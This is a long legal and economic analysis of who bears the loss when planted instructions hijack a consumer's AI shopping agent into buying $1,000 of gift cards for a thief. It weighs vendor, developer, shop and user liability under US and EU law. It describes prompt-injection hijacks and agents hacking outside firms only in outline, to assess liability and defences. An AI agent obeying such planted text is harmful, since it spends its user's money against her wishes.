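Volunteers who give away open-source software have no revenue to pay damages with, and many would stop if they faced lawsuits. In 2017 thieves stole data on about 147 million people from the credit bureau Equifax through a flaw in Apache Struts, a free component for building websites. Suing the volunteers behind Struts would have been pointless, since they had published a fix about two months before the theft began and Equifax hadn't installed it. The usual answer is to hold the company that uses the component responsible, as the 2023 strategy proposed.

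This answer fails when no company supplies the agent. If volunteers provide it for free and Ana runs it on her own computer, she has no vendor to sue. The company that hosts the language model might be the only business involved.

Liability may also slow down releases and burden small companies that can't get insurance. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that several Republican senators answered calls for AI regulation by warning against falling behind China. Liability is meant to cause some delay. Delta's complaint, for example, is that CrowdStrike sent its update to everyone at once. But security fixes are releases too, and a company that tests a fix for an extra month leaves its users exposed for that month. Nobody knows how much liability would slow releases, because software makers have paid so rarely that there is little evidence.

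### Whether a safer design was available

The standard American test for a dangerous product design appears in the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability (1998). A design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risk, and omitting it made the product not reasonably safe. The plaintiff normally has to show that the alternative was feasible when the company sold the product. Courts weigh how much the alternative would have cost and how much less useful it would have made the product. This resembles the Hand formula, with an alternative design in place of a precaution.

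The test varies by state. In California, a plaintiff can instead argue that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Or she can show that the design caused her injury, and the maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Ana would much prefer that the vendor bear this burden, since it has the evidence.

Her vendor's best reply is that no safer alternative exists. Every language model can be hijacked, and perhaps that will always be true. An older Restatement has a category for "unavoidably unsafe" products, such as the rabies vaccine of the time, which could have terrible side effects but was far less dangerous than the disease. A maker who prepared such a product properly and gave adequate warnings was not strictly liable. Courts have applied the category mainly to drugs and vaccines.

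This reply treats the model as the whole product, but Ana bought an agent that also includes payment code, permissions and approval screens, all of which the vendor can redesign. The table compares four alternatives with an agent that has no protection, using the report's invented figures for Ana. The CaMeL row adds $9.60 a year for the cheaper model's extra computing to $14 for the seven more errands in 100 that CaMeL would fail to finish, at an assumed $2 each.

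| Alternative design | Yearly cost per user | Loss prevented | Reasonable alternative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment checks | $3.00 | $16 | Yes |
| Monthly spending limit | $2.00 | $16 | Yes |
| CaMeL | $23.60 | At most $20 | Probably not |
| Agent that can't pay for anything | The whole shopping service | $20 | No, a different product |

CaMeL looks better when more money is at stake. If a hijack of a company's bank account would cost $50,000, the expected loss at the same 2 per cent risk is $1,000 a year. Payment checks reduce that to $200, and CaMeL could prevent up to all of the remainder for about $110, even with the more expensive model. CaMeL could therefore be a reasonable alternative design for a business agent even if it is not one for Ana's.

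In *Linegar v. Armour of America* (1990), a federal appeals court overturned a verdict against a maker of bullet-resistant vests because a manufacturer doesn't have to sell only the safest possible version of its product. The widow of a Missouri state trooper had won the verdict after a gunman killed him with a shot that entered his side, between the vest's front and back panels. Vests that covered the sides existed, but they were hotter and harder to move in. An agent vendor could argue similarly that a customer who wants a locked-down agent is free to buy one.

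But anyone who put on that vest could see where it stopped, while Ana can't see whether her agent has a payment check and so never chose to go without one. New York's highest court set out a related rule in *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999), a case about a bus sold without an optional reversing alarm. A seller can leave off a safety feature if the buyer knows the product well, knows the feature is available, and can weigh the risks. The product must also be reasonably safe without the feature in some normal uses. Unlike a bus company, a consumer who has never heard of planted instructions couldn't meet the conditions for buyers, so a vendor that hides its spending limit in a settings menu would have a weak defence.

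So a more restricted agent can count as the alternative if it still does the job the customer bought it for. Having a shopping agent ask before it buys gift cards barely changes it, but taking away its payment card leaves it able only to search. Ana should therefore be able to show a defect if her agent had neither payment checks nor a working limit. She may still lose, because American product liability generally excludes purely financial loss, much as negligence does.

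### The European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* removes several of these obstacles. Article 2(1) applies it to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still covers earlier products. An older agent can come under the new rules if an update substantially modifies it, because the directive's explanatory recitals treat such an update as a new release.

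A directive generally binds private companies only through national laws, which member states must have in place by the same date. Some will be late. Five days before the deadline, Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament.

If the planted text makes Ana's agent delete the only copies of her family photos instead of buying gift cards, she can claim under Article 8(1) against the vendor as the agent's manufacturer, and against the model developer if the model was a defective component. Article 4(1) counts software as a product, and the recitals confirm that this applies to cloud services and AI systems. Free software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a product is responsible for the result.

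The vendor's responsibility for outside tools depends on how Ana came to use them. If the vendor supplied the price-comparison tool or agreed to the connection, the tool counts as within its control. Making a connection technically possible is not enough, so a vendor that supports an open standard such as MCP may not be liable for every defective tool a user adds. It would still be liable for an agent that is itself too easy to hijack.

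Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider cybersecurity requirements and the foreseeable effects of other products used with the product, which for an agent would include tools. A warning doesn't make a defective product safe. A product isn't defective merely because a better one exists, so Ana can't win just by pointing to a rival with a lower attack rate.

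Article 13(1) prevents a vendor from reducing its liability by blaming a third party when a defect and the third party's act together cause the damage. The recitals give the example of someone exploiting a security vulnerability. This rule settles a question that American courts argue about under the heading of superseding cause. Article 15 also overrides licence terms that exclude or limit the vendor's liability.

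Ana's claim also becomes easier to prove. Once she has made it plausible, Article 9 lets her demand relevant evidence from the vendor, and if the vendor withholds it, the court presumes a defect. Article 10(4) also requires the court to presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and she shows that they are likely. The recitals give explaining the inner workings of an AI system as an example of such difficulty. The vendor can rebut all these presumptions.

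Article 11(1)(e) gives companies a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That won't help much with planted instructions, which everyone in the industry knows about, because the defence depends on whether a defect could be discovered, not whether it could be fixed. If the flaw can't be fixed, a vendor could still argue that its product isn't defective in the first place, because the public may not be entitled to expect safety that no company can deliver.

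A marketplace that only lists tools is less likely to be liable. Under Article 8, it can be liable if its presentation of a tool leads consumers to think that the marketplace or someone under its control is the supplier, and it then fails to identify the tool's supplier or a responsible company in the EU within a month of being asked. This could apply to a paid store with anonymous publishers. The directive may not cover some hostile add-ons at all, because it doesn't treat information as a product, and a "skill" made only of written instructions resembles a document more than a program.

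### Why a stolen $1,000 falls outside it

Article 6 is an obstacle for Ana because it covers only death and personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that the victim doesn't use professionally. Under the recitals, purely financial loss and privacy infringements don't trigger liability by themselves. Ana's prospects therefore depend heavily on what the thief makes the agent do.

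| What the hijacked agent does | Can Ana claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Deletes her only copies of family photos | Yes, for the resulting losses |
| Deletes photos that she can restore free from a backup | Probably nothing to claim |
| Deletes files she uses for work | No |
| Turns off her heating, so that a pipe bursts and floods her home | Yes |
| Sends her private files to a stranger | No, though data protection law may help |
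| Spends $1,000 on gift cards | No |

ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for companies that sell agents under their own brand, which will be liable without fault for harm to people but not for lost money. Even if Ana argued that her bank balance is property, the gift card purchase didn't damage or destroy anything she owned, and the recital on financial loss seems to describe her situation exactly.

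The distinction between losing data and losing money looks even stranger with cryptocurrency. If a hijacked agent deletes the only copy of the key to Ana's wallet, she has lost data, and the directive covers the resulting material losses. She probably has no claim if the agent sends the coins to a thief instead, even though she loses the same amount.

This gives vendors the wrong incentives for prevention. A vendor facing only this directive has a reason to stop its agent from deleting files but hardly any reason to check payments, although thieves have much more to gain from payments. Some defences, such as a model that resists planted text, reduce both risks, but payment checks and spending limits reduce only the payment risk. Legislators made the exclusion because they didn't want every disappointing product to lead to a lawsuit over lost profits, but it also covers stolen payments, the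 most obvious aim of a thief who hijacks a shopping agent. Article 6(3) leaves other national liability rules in place, so Ana can still sue for negligence or breach of contract where her country allows it.

### Rules that could fill the gap

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (2024) regulates the security of products with digital elements. As adopted, it required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities from 11 September 2026, and its main duties apply from 11 December 2027. Those duties include supplying security updates and, subject to a risk assessment, selling products without known exploitable vulnerabilities. It is unclear how an agent could meet the last requirement when its best-known vulnerability has no complete fix. Regulators will presumably have to accept safeguards that limit the damage.

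The Act doesn't give Ana a right to compensation, but it can support a product liability claim. heise online's *Software providers beware* explains that courts presume a defect when a product breaks statutory safety requirements. For most of the Act's duties, this presumption won't be available until a year after the directive starts to apply, and even then the directive won't cover stolen money.

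The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have been more useful to Ana. It would have eased the burden of proof in fault-based claims over AI and left national law to decide which losses could be compensated. In a country that allows negligence claims for financial loss, she could have used it against her vendor. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law.

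Some members of the European Parliament want to revive the AI Liability Directive, especially since AI agents broke into outside companies' systems in 2026. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules and the centre-right argued that the AI Act was enough. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, who heads the Commission's technology policy, also considers the Act sufficient. The Act regulates how companies build and sell AI systems but doesn't provide for compensation.

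In the United States, the most developed bill is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, it would classify AI systems as products and let victims sue under federal law. PolicyRisk lists four grounds for suing a developer: careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise, and a product that was dangerous when sold. As introduced, the bill appears to include financial injury in its definition of harm. If the bill passed with that definition, Ana would have the claim that the European directive denies her.

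However, the bill might hold the wrong company liable. According to the National Law Review, a deployer can ask a court to dismiss the claim against it if the developer is available and solvent. If courts regarded Ana's vendor as a deployer of someone else's model, the claim would move to the model developer, which doesn't control payment checks. The claim would stay with the vendor, which can prevent the loss at the lowest cost, if courts regarded it as the agent's developer. The bill gained more cosponsors in March 2026 but doesn't seem to have advanced since.

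Newer proposals respond mainly to agents that hack outsiders. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill in October 2026 that would make developers and operators civilly and criminally liable for hacking by agents. Hawley had described a standard that would hold AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. A vendor with mediocre payment checks is probably not reckless. At the Senate hearing where Hawley promoted the plan, the law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers instead. A week later, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. That law might not cover Ana, because she is the agent's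 own user.

Another Senate draft could reduce Ana's options. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would create a duty of care for AI companies and override state AI laws. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. If only the government could enforce the duty, Ana would recover nothing from it. If the draft overrode statutes such as California's AB 316, her vendor could again argue that the AI acted on its own.

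## The user's authority and the user's carelessness

Ana's claims so far all concern what the companies did wrong. The companies can answer that the purchase was legally hers because her own agent made it, and that she was careless.

People often confuse the user's authority with the user's carelessness, but the two have different consequences. If the purchase counts as Ana's, she owes the shop the price however careful she was. If she was careless, she may recover less from the vendor even if the purchase doesn't count as hers. For example, a contract signed by a trusted manager can bind an employer who did nothing careless, while someone who leaves a wallet on a train has been careless but hasn't agreed to pay for what the finder buys.

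### What a human assistant could commit Ana to

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, the principal, and under the principal's control. Suppose Ana had sent a human assistant to buy the headphones. He could commit her to a purchase if he had actual authority, which means he reasonably believed, from what she had said or done, that she wanted him to make that purchase.

Instructions never cover everything, so actual authority includes implied authority to do what the task reasonably requires. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a boss who tells an assistant at 3 p.m. to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant chooses a $150 courier over services that cost $100 and $75. He probably had authority to choose it because the document was urgent and the boss had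 given no other instructions.

An assistant sent to buy headphones couldn't reasonably think Ana wanted him to send $1,000 of gift cards to a stranger. If a shop's price list contained a note with that instruction, he would know the note didn't come from her. The hijacked purchase therefore fails the test for actual authority.

The purchase might still bind Ana through apparent authority, which protects an outsider who reasonably believes, because of something the principal said or did, that the agent has authority. Desai and Riedl explain that without this protection, principals could keep the profitable contracts and disown the bad ones, and nobody could rely on an agent. If Ana introduces her assistant to a shop as her buyer and doesn't mention his $200 limit, the shop can hold her to a larger order.

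When Ana lets software log in to a shop under her name with her card, a shop that doesn't know it is dealing with software thinks it is dealing with Ana, so it isn't relying on an agent's authority. Frankfurt Kurnit regards the position of consumers who shop through AI agents as unsettled, and expects it to depend on how the consumer set up the agent and what confirmations the agent asked for.

A principal can also approve an unauthorised purchase afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. Knowingly accepting the benefits can count as approval. Ana gets no benefit from gift cards that went to a stranger. But if the planted text had made the agent buy $1,000 headphones instead of a $200 pair, and she had kept using them after learning what happened, she would probably have ratified the purchase.

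### Where the comparison with a person breaks down

An AI agent can't be an agent in this legal sense, because the relationship requires two persons who both consent to it. The Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006) treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it.

Riedl and Desai describe a human assistant who has permission to spend $100 on postage and spends $150. If the extra spending was beyond his authority, he owes the $50 himself. Because an AI agent isn't a person and can't owe money, the user, the seller or the company that built the software has to bear the loss.

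Kolt (2026) doubts that the usual methods of controlling human agents, such as incentives and monitoring, will work on systems that make uninterpretable decisions very quickly. Desai and Riedl likewise advise against applying agency law directly to AI agents, and would instead use it to identify harms that engineers should prevent.

Calling the agent an instrument can also leave Ana worse off. A principal usually isn't bound by a purchase that her assistant had neither actual nor apparent authority to make, but a person who uses an instrument is generally responsible for whatever it does.

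### The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act

American lawmakers adopted the tool view long before language models existed. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model statute that every state except New York has enacted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. It covers "electronic agents", programs that act without a person reviewing each step. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if no person knew what the programs were doing. The drafters explained that whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for the results, since the tool "has no independent volition of its own". They also expected that artificial intelligence might make programs more autonomous, and left courts to adapt the definition of "electronic agent".

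Section 9 attributes an electronic order to a person if it was "the act of the person". Under the drafters' comments, this includes the acts of the person's electronic agent, so the shop would say the order was Ana's. But the comments also allow for proof of fraud or forgery, and mention the possibility that "a hacker intervened".

A hijack fits neither description well. The thief never logged in to Ana's account, and every password and card check would confirm that the order came from her agent. But those checks wouldn't show whose instructions the agent was following. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that MCP and other technical standards can establish that an agent had technical permission to act, but not whether anyone validly gave it legal authority.

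Even if the order counts as Ana's act, its legal effect under section 9 depends on the circumstances and on other law. The federal E-SIGN Act has much the same gap. It recognises contracts made by electronic agents whose actions are "legally attributable to the person to be bound", but does not specify when actions are attributable.

Section 10, which deals with errors, doesn't help Ana because her agent made the mistake. The section lets a person who makes a mistake while dealing with a shop's computer cancel the order if the computer gave her no chance to correct it. She must tell the shop promptly, return what she received, and not have benefited from it. This helps someone who types 1,000 when she means 100. Even if the section covered Ana, a confirmation page would defeat her claim, and a hijacked agent can click through that page by itself.

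Another part of section 10 applies when the buyer and seller have agreed on a procedure for catching errors. If only one of them follows it, and the other would have caught the error by doing so, the one who followed it can cancel. If Ana and the shop had agreed to confirm every gift card order by text message, and the shop shipped this one without texting her, she would have a good argument for cancelling. The drafters reasoned that the party who skipped the procedure was in the best position to avoid the problem, which is close to Calabresi's test. Few shoppers have such an agreement, though, and without one Ana has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

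### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The Air Canada chatbot case is also the best-known decision on who is responsible for what an AI system says, although the chatbot belonged to a company rather than a customer. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that customers could apply for the reduction up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket, but another page of the airline's website ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for two flights, and the airline then refused a partial refund.

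In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that its chatbot was a separate entity. Civil Resolution Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the website and the airline was responsible for everything on it. He awarded $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

This was a small-claims decision from British Columbia that doesn't bind other courts, and it didn't involve a hijacked chatbot. Rivers also found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate, so the airline didn't lose simply because it owned the chatbot.

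The shop could cite the case against Ana by comparing her to the airline, because software acting for her placed the order. Ana could cite it against the vendor by comparing herself to Moffatt, because she was a customer relying on a company's software. The comparison with Moffatt is closer, since the vendor built the agent and Ana can't change how it works. Rivers also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the airline's website against another, which may help a user who trusted what her agent told her.

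### Whether the shop can keep the money

The shop in Ana's case sold genuine gift cards and knew nothing about the hijack. Under the law of mistake, a buyer who was the only one mistaken has a much better chance of cancelling the sale if the seller had reason to know.

UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, takes a similar approach in its Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024). Article 7 generally attributes an automated system's action to the person using it, even if the result was unexpected. Countries can choose to adopt article 8, which prevents the other party from relying on the action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that the user didn't expect it. The official guide applies article 8 to interference by third parties, which would include a hijack.

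Ana probably meets the condition about her own expectations, but a single $1,000 order gives the shop little reason for suspicion. If fifty agents from the same vendor ordered identical cards for the same recipient within an hour, the shop should notice. A seller who planted the hostile text would have no right to rely on the resulting order.

An honest shop therefore has a good chance of keeping the money under contract law, although no court seems to have decided the point for a hijacked agent. Even if a court found no contract, someone who receives a payment in good faith and then gives up something because of it usually has a defence to repaying. The payment might still be reversed under the card network's rules.

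The timing of Ana's complaint should matter. Until someone spends the gift cards, the shop can cancel them and refund her at almost no cost. After that, a refund costs it $1,000. If the shop earns 5 per cent on gift cards, it needs twenty more sales of that size to recover the loss. The shop also knows less than the vendor about what happened. It could hold large gift card orders for a day, which would give Ana time to complain but would annoy customers who need a gift the same day.

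If the shop keeps the money, Ana can still sue the vendor. UNCITRAL's model law does not affect such claims, because it covers only whom an automated action is attributed to, not who must finally pay for it. Wagman (2026) observes in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* that no rule yet allocates the loss when an agent stays within its spending authority but departs from what its user wanted.

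### From a complete bar to a reduced award

When Ana sues the vendor, the vendor can raise her carelessness as a defense. Under the old rule of contributory negligence, any carelessness of hers that helped cause the loss would defeat her whole claim. The rule goes back to *Butterfield v. Forrester* (1809), in which an English court refused damages to a man who rode fast into a pole the defendant had left across the road. Courts later softened the rule by allowing a careless victim to recover if the defendant had the last clear chance to prevent the accident. Ana could argue that the vendor had that chance because it could have checked the payment just before the money left.

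Most American states have replaced the old rule with comparative negligence, which reduces the award by the victim's share of the fault. A few, including Maryland and Virginia, have kept it. If a court finds Ana 30 per cent at fault, she recovers

$1,000 × (1 − 0.30) = $700

Under pure comparative negligence, this calculation applies whatever her share of the fault. Under the modified version, some states deny her any recovery if her share is 50 per cent or more, and others only if it is more than 50 per cent.

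| Ana's share of the fault | Contributory negligence | Pure comparative | Modified, barred at 50% | Modified, barred above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 30% | $0 | $700 | $700 | $700 |
| 50% | $0 | $500 | $0 | $500 |
| 60% | $0 | $400 | $0 | $0 |

Juries have no formula for setting each side's share of the loss. They compare how badly each side behaved and how much that behavior contributed to the loss, so the result is hard to predict.

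### What the defence adds to strict liability

In Brown's model of negligence, a defence based on the user's carelessness adds nothing, because the user already bears any losses that occur when the vendor has been careful. Under strict liability the defence can matter, because a user who expects a full refund has no financial reason to be careful.

Whether Ana sets a spending limit can depend on who bears the loss. Suppose the vendor is strictly liable and runs its payment checks, which leaves an expected loss of $4 a year. Setting a limit would take $2 of Ana's time and cut that loss to 80 cents, so it is worth doing. But the vendor would get the $3.20 saving, so Ana wouldn't bother. If she lost her whole claim by not setting a limit, she would face the $4 loss herself and would set one.

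Comparative negligence gives her a weaker incentive. If courts would reduce her award by 30 per cent, skipping the limit costs her an expected $1.20, less than the $2 cost of setting one. Setting the limit would save her money only if her share of the fault were more than 50 per cent. The old rule gives her more reason to be careful, but it can leave her with the entire loss even when the vendor behaved much worse than she did.

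All this assumes that Ana knows the liability rule and thinks about it while setting up her agent, which seems unlikely. Even if the law entitles her to a refund, getting one takes time and may not work, so she has reason to be careful anyway. A vendor is much more likely to respond to liability.

Strict liability saves money by avoiding arguments about who was careful. A broad defence of user carelessness brings those arguments back, and the vendor holds most of the records. A defence limited to obvious carelessness would cause fewer disputes and still discourage the worst behaviour.

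### Which of Ana's choices would be careless

The Hand formula can separate obvious carelessness from ordinary behaviour. The table uses the earlier invented figures, plus an assumed cost of $100 for an expert to spend one hour inspecting a tool.

| Precaution Ana could take | Cost to her | Loss prevented if the vendor has no payment checks | Loss prevented if it has them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read every approval request for a year | $15 | $8 | $1.60 |
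| Set a monthly spending limit for a year | $2 | $16 | $3.20 |
| Read one alert about $1,000 of gift cards | 5 cents | About $20 | About $4 |
| Have an expert inspect a new tool | $100 | At most $20 | At most $4 |

A user who doesn't read every request isn't careless in either column. With 300 requests a year, reading each one takes about 5 cents' worth of her time and prevents less than 3 cents of losses on average. A vendor that buries one dangerous request among hundreds of routine ones shouldn't be able to blame her for missing it.

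Users have more reason to read a specific alert. Suppose Ana buys $1,000 of gift cards for someone once a year and faces a 2 per cent annual risk of a hijack. About one in 51 alerts about such a purchase would then be for one made by a thief, so approving an alert without reading it carries an expected loss of nearly $20, almost 400 times the cost of reading it. If the alert clearly named the amount and the recipient, and Ana approved it anyway, a court could fairly assign her a large share of the fault.

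Gabison and Xian discuss a related doctrine, negligent supervision, under which people who delegate work must take reasonable care to monitor it. They point out that users can monitor an AI agent only if its design lets them see and understand what it is doing. Whether Ana supervised the agent carelessly therefore depends partly on what the vendor shows her.

Wide permissions are harder to judge. Giving the agent a card with no limit looks careless if the vendor has no payment checks and offers a limit that is easy to find. If the vendor runs checks and the developer has trained the model well, a limit costs $2 and prevents only $1.60 of losses, so it isn't worth setting. Ana can't tell which situation she is in, so a court should ask what the vendor told her. If the vendor had promised to check every payment, she could reasonably have skipped the limit. If she had also connected her email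 for no good reason, that would matter to the gift card loss only if it helped the thief.

Installing an unvetted tool isn't always careless either. Ana can't inspect code, and even marketplaces' scanners miss some malicious tools. Often the agent picks the tool without consulting her. But she can usually choose a listed tool over one from a stranger's link with very little effort. If the vendor had blocked a particular tool as dangerous and told her so, she would have little excuse for overriding the block.

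The traditional American rule for strict product liability drew a similar distinction. A buyer who failed to discover a defect could still recover from the seller, but one who knew of the danger and unreasonably used the product anyway could lose the claim. Many states now reduce the award instead.

### Warnings and "use at your own risk"

A notice that Ana uses the agent at her own risk could help the vendor as a contract term. Burgess thinks that accepting such terms makes the user responsible for using the tool safely and leaves the provider responsible only for serious bugs. He concedes that people often accept the terms with "only half a thought in the distant past".

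Proskauer found that the terms for early AI devices often went further and required users to indemnify (repay) the company for claims arising from their use. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce online terms that the company hid or that are too one-sided. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), California's supreme court refused to enforce a release that a hospital required patients to sign, partly because they needed treatment and couldn't bargain. Ana can buy headphones without an agent, so she would find it harder to escape her vendor's terms on those grounds.

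A warning can be evidence of what the user knew. A general warning, such as "AI agents may make mistakes or be manipulated," gives her nothing to do except stop using the product, so it shouldn't make her careless for using the agent as the vendor advertised. A user who sees "This tool's reply contains an instruction to buy gift cards" knows about a particular danger while she can still avoid it.

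Under the Restatement on product liability, a maker generally can't rely on a warning when it could reasonably have designed the danger out. A vendor that relies on a notice instead of cheap, effective payment checks should therefore still be liable. If courts gave much weight to general warnings, vendors would add more of them, and users would be even less likely to notice the specific ones.

### Business users

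A company that uses an agent to pay suppliers has more reason to be careful than Ana does. On the earlier figures, reading every approval is worthwhile once a hijack could cost nearly $27,000, so the company could be careless for not reading them all, even though Ana can reasonably choose not to.

Business users also start from a weaker legal position. UNCITRAL's guide begins from the principle that a party using an automated system in its trade bears the risk of what the system does, with article 8 as an exception. Courts are more willing to hold businesses to terms that limit liability, as happened to the building contractor with the faulty bidding software.

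Not knowing that its staff use AI agents without approval may not help a company much. Blycha and colleagues believe that this now happens in most organisations, often without the directors' knowledge. They argue that directors ought to know about it, and that published incidents have made the danger foreseeable.

Frankfurt Kurnit notes that a business can negotiate with the vendor for an indemnity covering unauthorised actions by the agent. The vendor may ask the business to have a person review the agent's decisions, and a business that agreed to this and then skipped the reviews would have trouble blaming the vendor. Standard terms may eventually make these negotiations cheaper. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft prepared for the European Law Institute, which had not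 approved it as of May 2026.

Small businesses may be as vulnerable as consumers but have less legal protection. A self-employed decorator who pays $20 a month for the same agent as Ana has no more bargaining power than she does and can't see any more of what the agent reads. But many consumer protection rules won't cover the decorator's business purchases, and a court may expect more care from someone using the agent for work.

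## Dividing the loss among several responsible parties

Two companies may have been careless even if Ana was not. Suppose a court decides that her vendor should have checked payments and that the developer should have trained its model to resist planted text, and it assigns 60 per cent of the responsibility to the vendor and 40 per cent to the developer. The court still has to decide how much Ana can collect from each company and what the companies owe each other.

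### Who pays Ana, and who pays whom afterwards

Under several liability, each company owes Ana only its own share, so she collects $600 from the vendor and $400 from the developer. Under joint and several liability, each company owes her the full $1,000, although she can collect it only once. She would probably pursue the vendor, whose name is on her bill. The vendor could then recover the $400 it paid on the developer's behalf through a claim for contribution. Courts usually set contribution shares either by fault or equally (Kornhauser and Revesz 1998, *Joint Tortfeasors*). With equal shares, the developer would owe $500 instead.

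If both companies can pay, the choice of rule mostly affects who has to collect from whom. It matters much more if the vendor is bankrupt. Under several liability, Ana gets only $400, from the developer. Under joint and several liability, the developer pays her $1,000 and is left with a worthless $600 claim against the vendor. According to the survey *Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability*, one reason for joint and several liability is that one wrongdoer can serve as another's insurer.

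A developer would call that unfair, and many state legislatures have limited joint and several liability because a company with a small share of the fault can end up paying everyone's share. But somebody has to bear the vendor's $600, and the developer was careless while Ana wasn't. The rule also doesn't guarantee her a refund, because if the developer had taken due care, it would owe nothing in negligence and her only claim would be against a bankrupt company.

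### When the thief gets most of the fault

So far the court has ignored the thief, who is more to blame than anyone else. Suppose it assigns him 70 per cent of the fault, the vendor 20 per cent and the developer 10 per cent, but nobody can find him.

| Rule | Ana bears | Vendor bears | Developer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $700 | $200 | $100 |
| Joint and several; the vendor absorbs the thief's share | $0 | $900 | $100 |
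| Joint and several; the companies split the thief's share by fault | $0 | $667 | $333 |

A victim in Texas can end up in the first row. The Texas Legislature's *Civil Practice and Remedies Code* lets a defendant ask the court to assign a share of responsibility to an unknown criminal. The defendant must allege the crime within 60 days of filing its first answer and give every identifying characteristic of the criminal that it knows. Each defendant then owes only its own percentage of the loss, unless that percentage is more than 50. If the thief is assigned 70 per cent, the companies' shares can't total more than 30 per cent, so Ana can't collect more than $300.

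The threshold also creates a sharp jump in what the vendor owes. A vendor with 50 per cent of the responsibility owes Ana $500, but one with 51 per cent owes her the whole $1,000. The vendor's lawyers would therefore put a lot of effort into arguing that the thief was more to blame.

Courts enforce the conditions for blaming an unknown person. Carroll's *Designating an Unknown Person as a Responsible Third Party* describes a 2024 Dallas appeal in which the defendants had alleged neither a crime nor the person's identifying characteristics, and the court refused to let them try again. Ana's vendor should meet these conditions easily, since it can plead an obvious fraud, the publisher's online handle and the address that received the gift cards.

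Giving the thief a share also weakens the vendor's incentive to prevent theft. Suppose that, once the developer has trained its model, payment checks would prevent $8 of losses per user each year. A vendor that pays 30 per cent of those losses saves $2.40 by running the checks, which cost $3, so it would skip them if it cared only about lawsuits.

#### The "very duty" rule

Bublick (2003), in *The End Game of Tort Reform*, objects to this kind of division because it can cancel the duty a court has just recognised. In one of her examples, from Nebraska, Brandon Teena (Teena Brandon in court records) reported a rape to a county sheriff, who made no effort to arrest the attackers. They murdered Brandon within a week. The trial court found the county negligent but assigned 85 per cent of the $80,000 non-economic award to the killers, which left the county owing $17,360.97, including economic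 damages. Nebraska's supreme court reversed that division because state law didn't allow a court to apportion damages between negligent and intentional wrongdoers.

The Restatement (Third) of Torts: Apportionment of Liability (2000) allows the comparison, but under section 14 a party that negligently fails to protect someone from the specific risk of an intentional wrong must pay the wrongdoer's share as well as its own. Bublick calls this the "very duty" rule. Payment checks exist largely to stop theft, so Ana's vendor would owe her its own 20 per cent and the thief's 70 per cent, or $900. She could collect the other $100 from the developer.

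It is uncertain whether a court would apply the rule to Ana. The Restatement's apportionment rules exclude many claims for purely financial loss, and states disagree about whether to compare negligent with intentional fault. When Bublick wrote, most courts that had considered the question refused to compare them, but a growing minority did. Utah's supreme court joined the minority in *Graves v. North Eastern Services* (2015). It held that a company must take care in hiring and supervising its employees, but also that fault under the state's apportionment statute includes intentional wrongs.

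Traditionally, a thief had to indemnify a merely negligent company, so a vendor that paid Ana $1,000 could recover all of it from him. The Restatement replaces this indemnity with contribution, so a thief who was caught and paid Ana in full could seek the careless vendor's $200 share. Bublick finds this result hard to justify, and the criticism seems right, though such claims are probably rare.

### How fixed shares weaken incentives

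Legislators could avoid arguments about fault by fixing the shares in advance, as Britain does when it splits the cost of refunds for bank transfer fraud 50:50 between the two payment firms involved. They could, for example, make the vendor and the developer each pay half of every hijack loss, whether or not they were careless.

In Ana's precaution table, the vendor runs its checks because they cost $3 and its half of the savings is at least $4. Training would then save another $2, but the developer would get only $1 of that and training costs $1.20, so the developer skips it. The total cost is $7 instead of the $6.20 it would be with training.

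The problem gets worse with four parties. Suppose the site and Ana also pay a quarter of the loss each. Neither gains enough to take its own precaution, and the result depends on the other two.

| Who acts | Vendor's cost | Developer's cost | Total for all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $5.00 | $5.00 | $20.00 |
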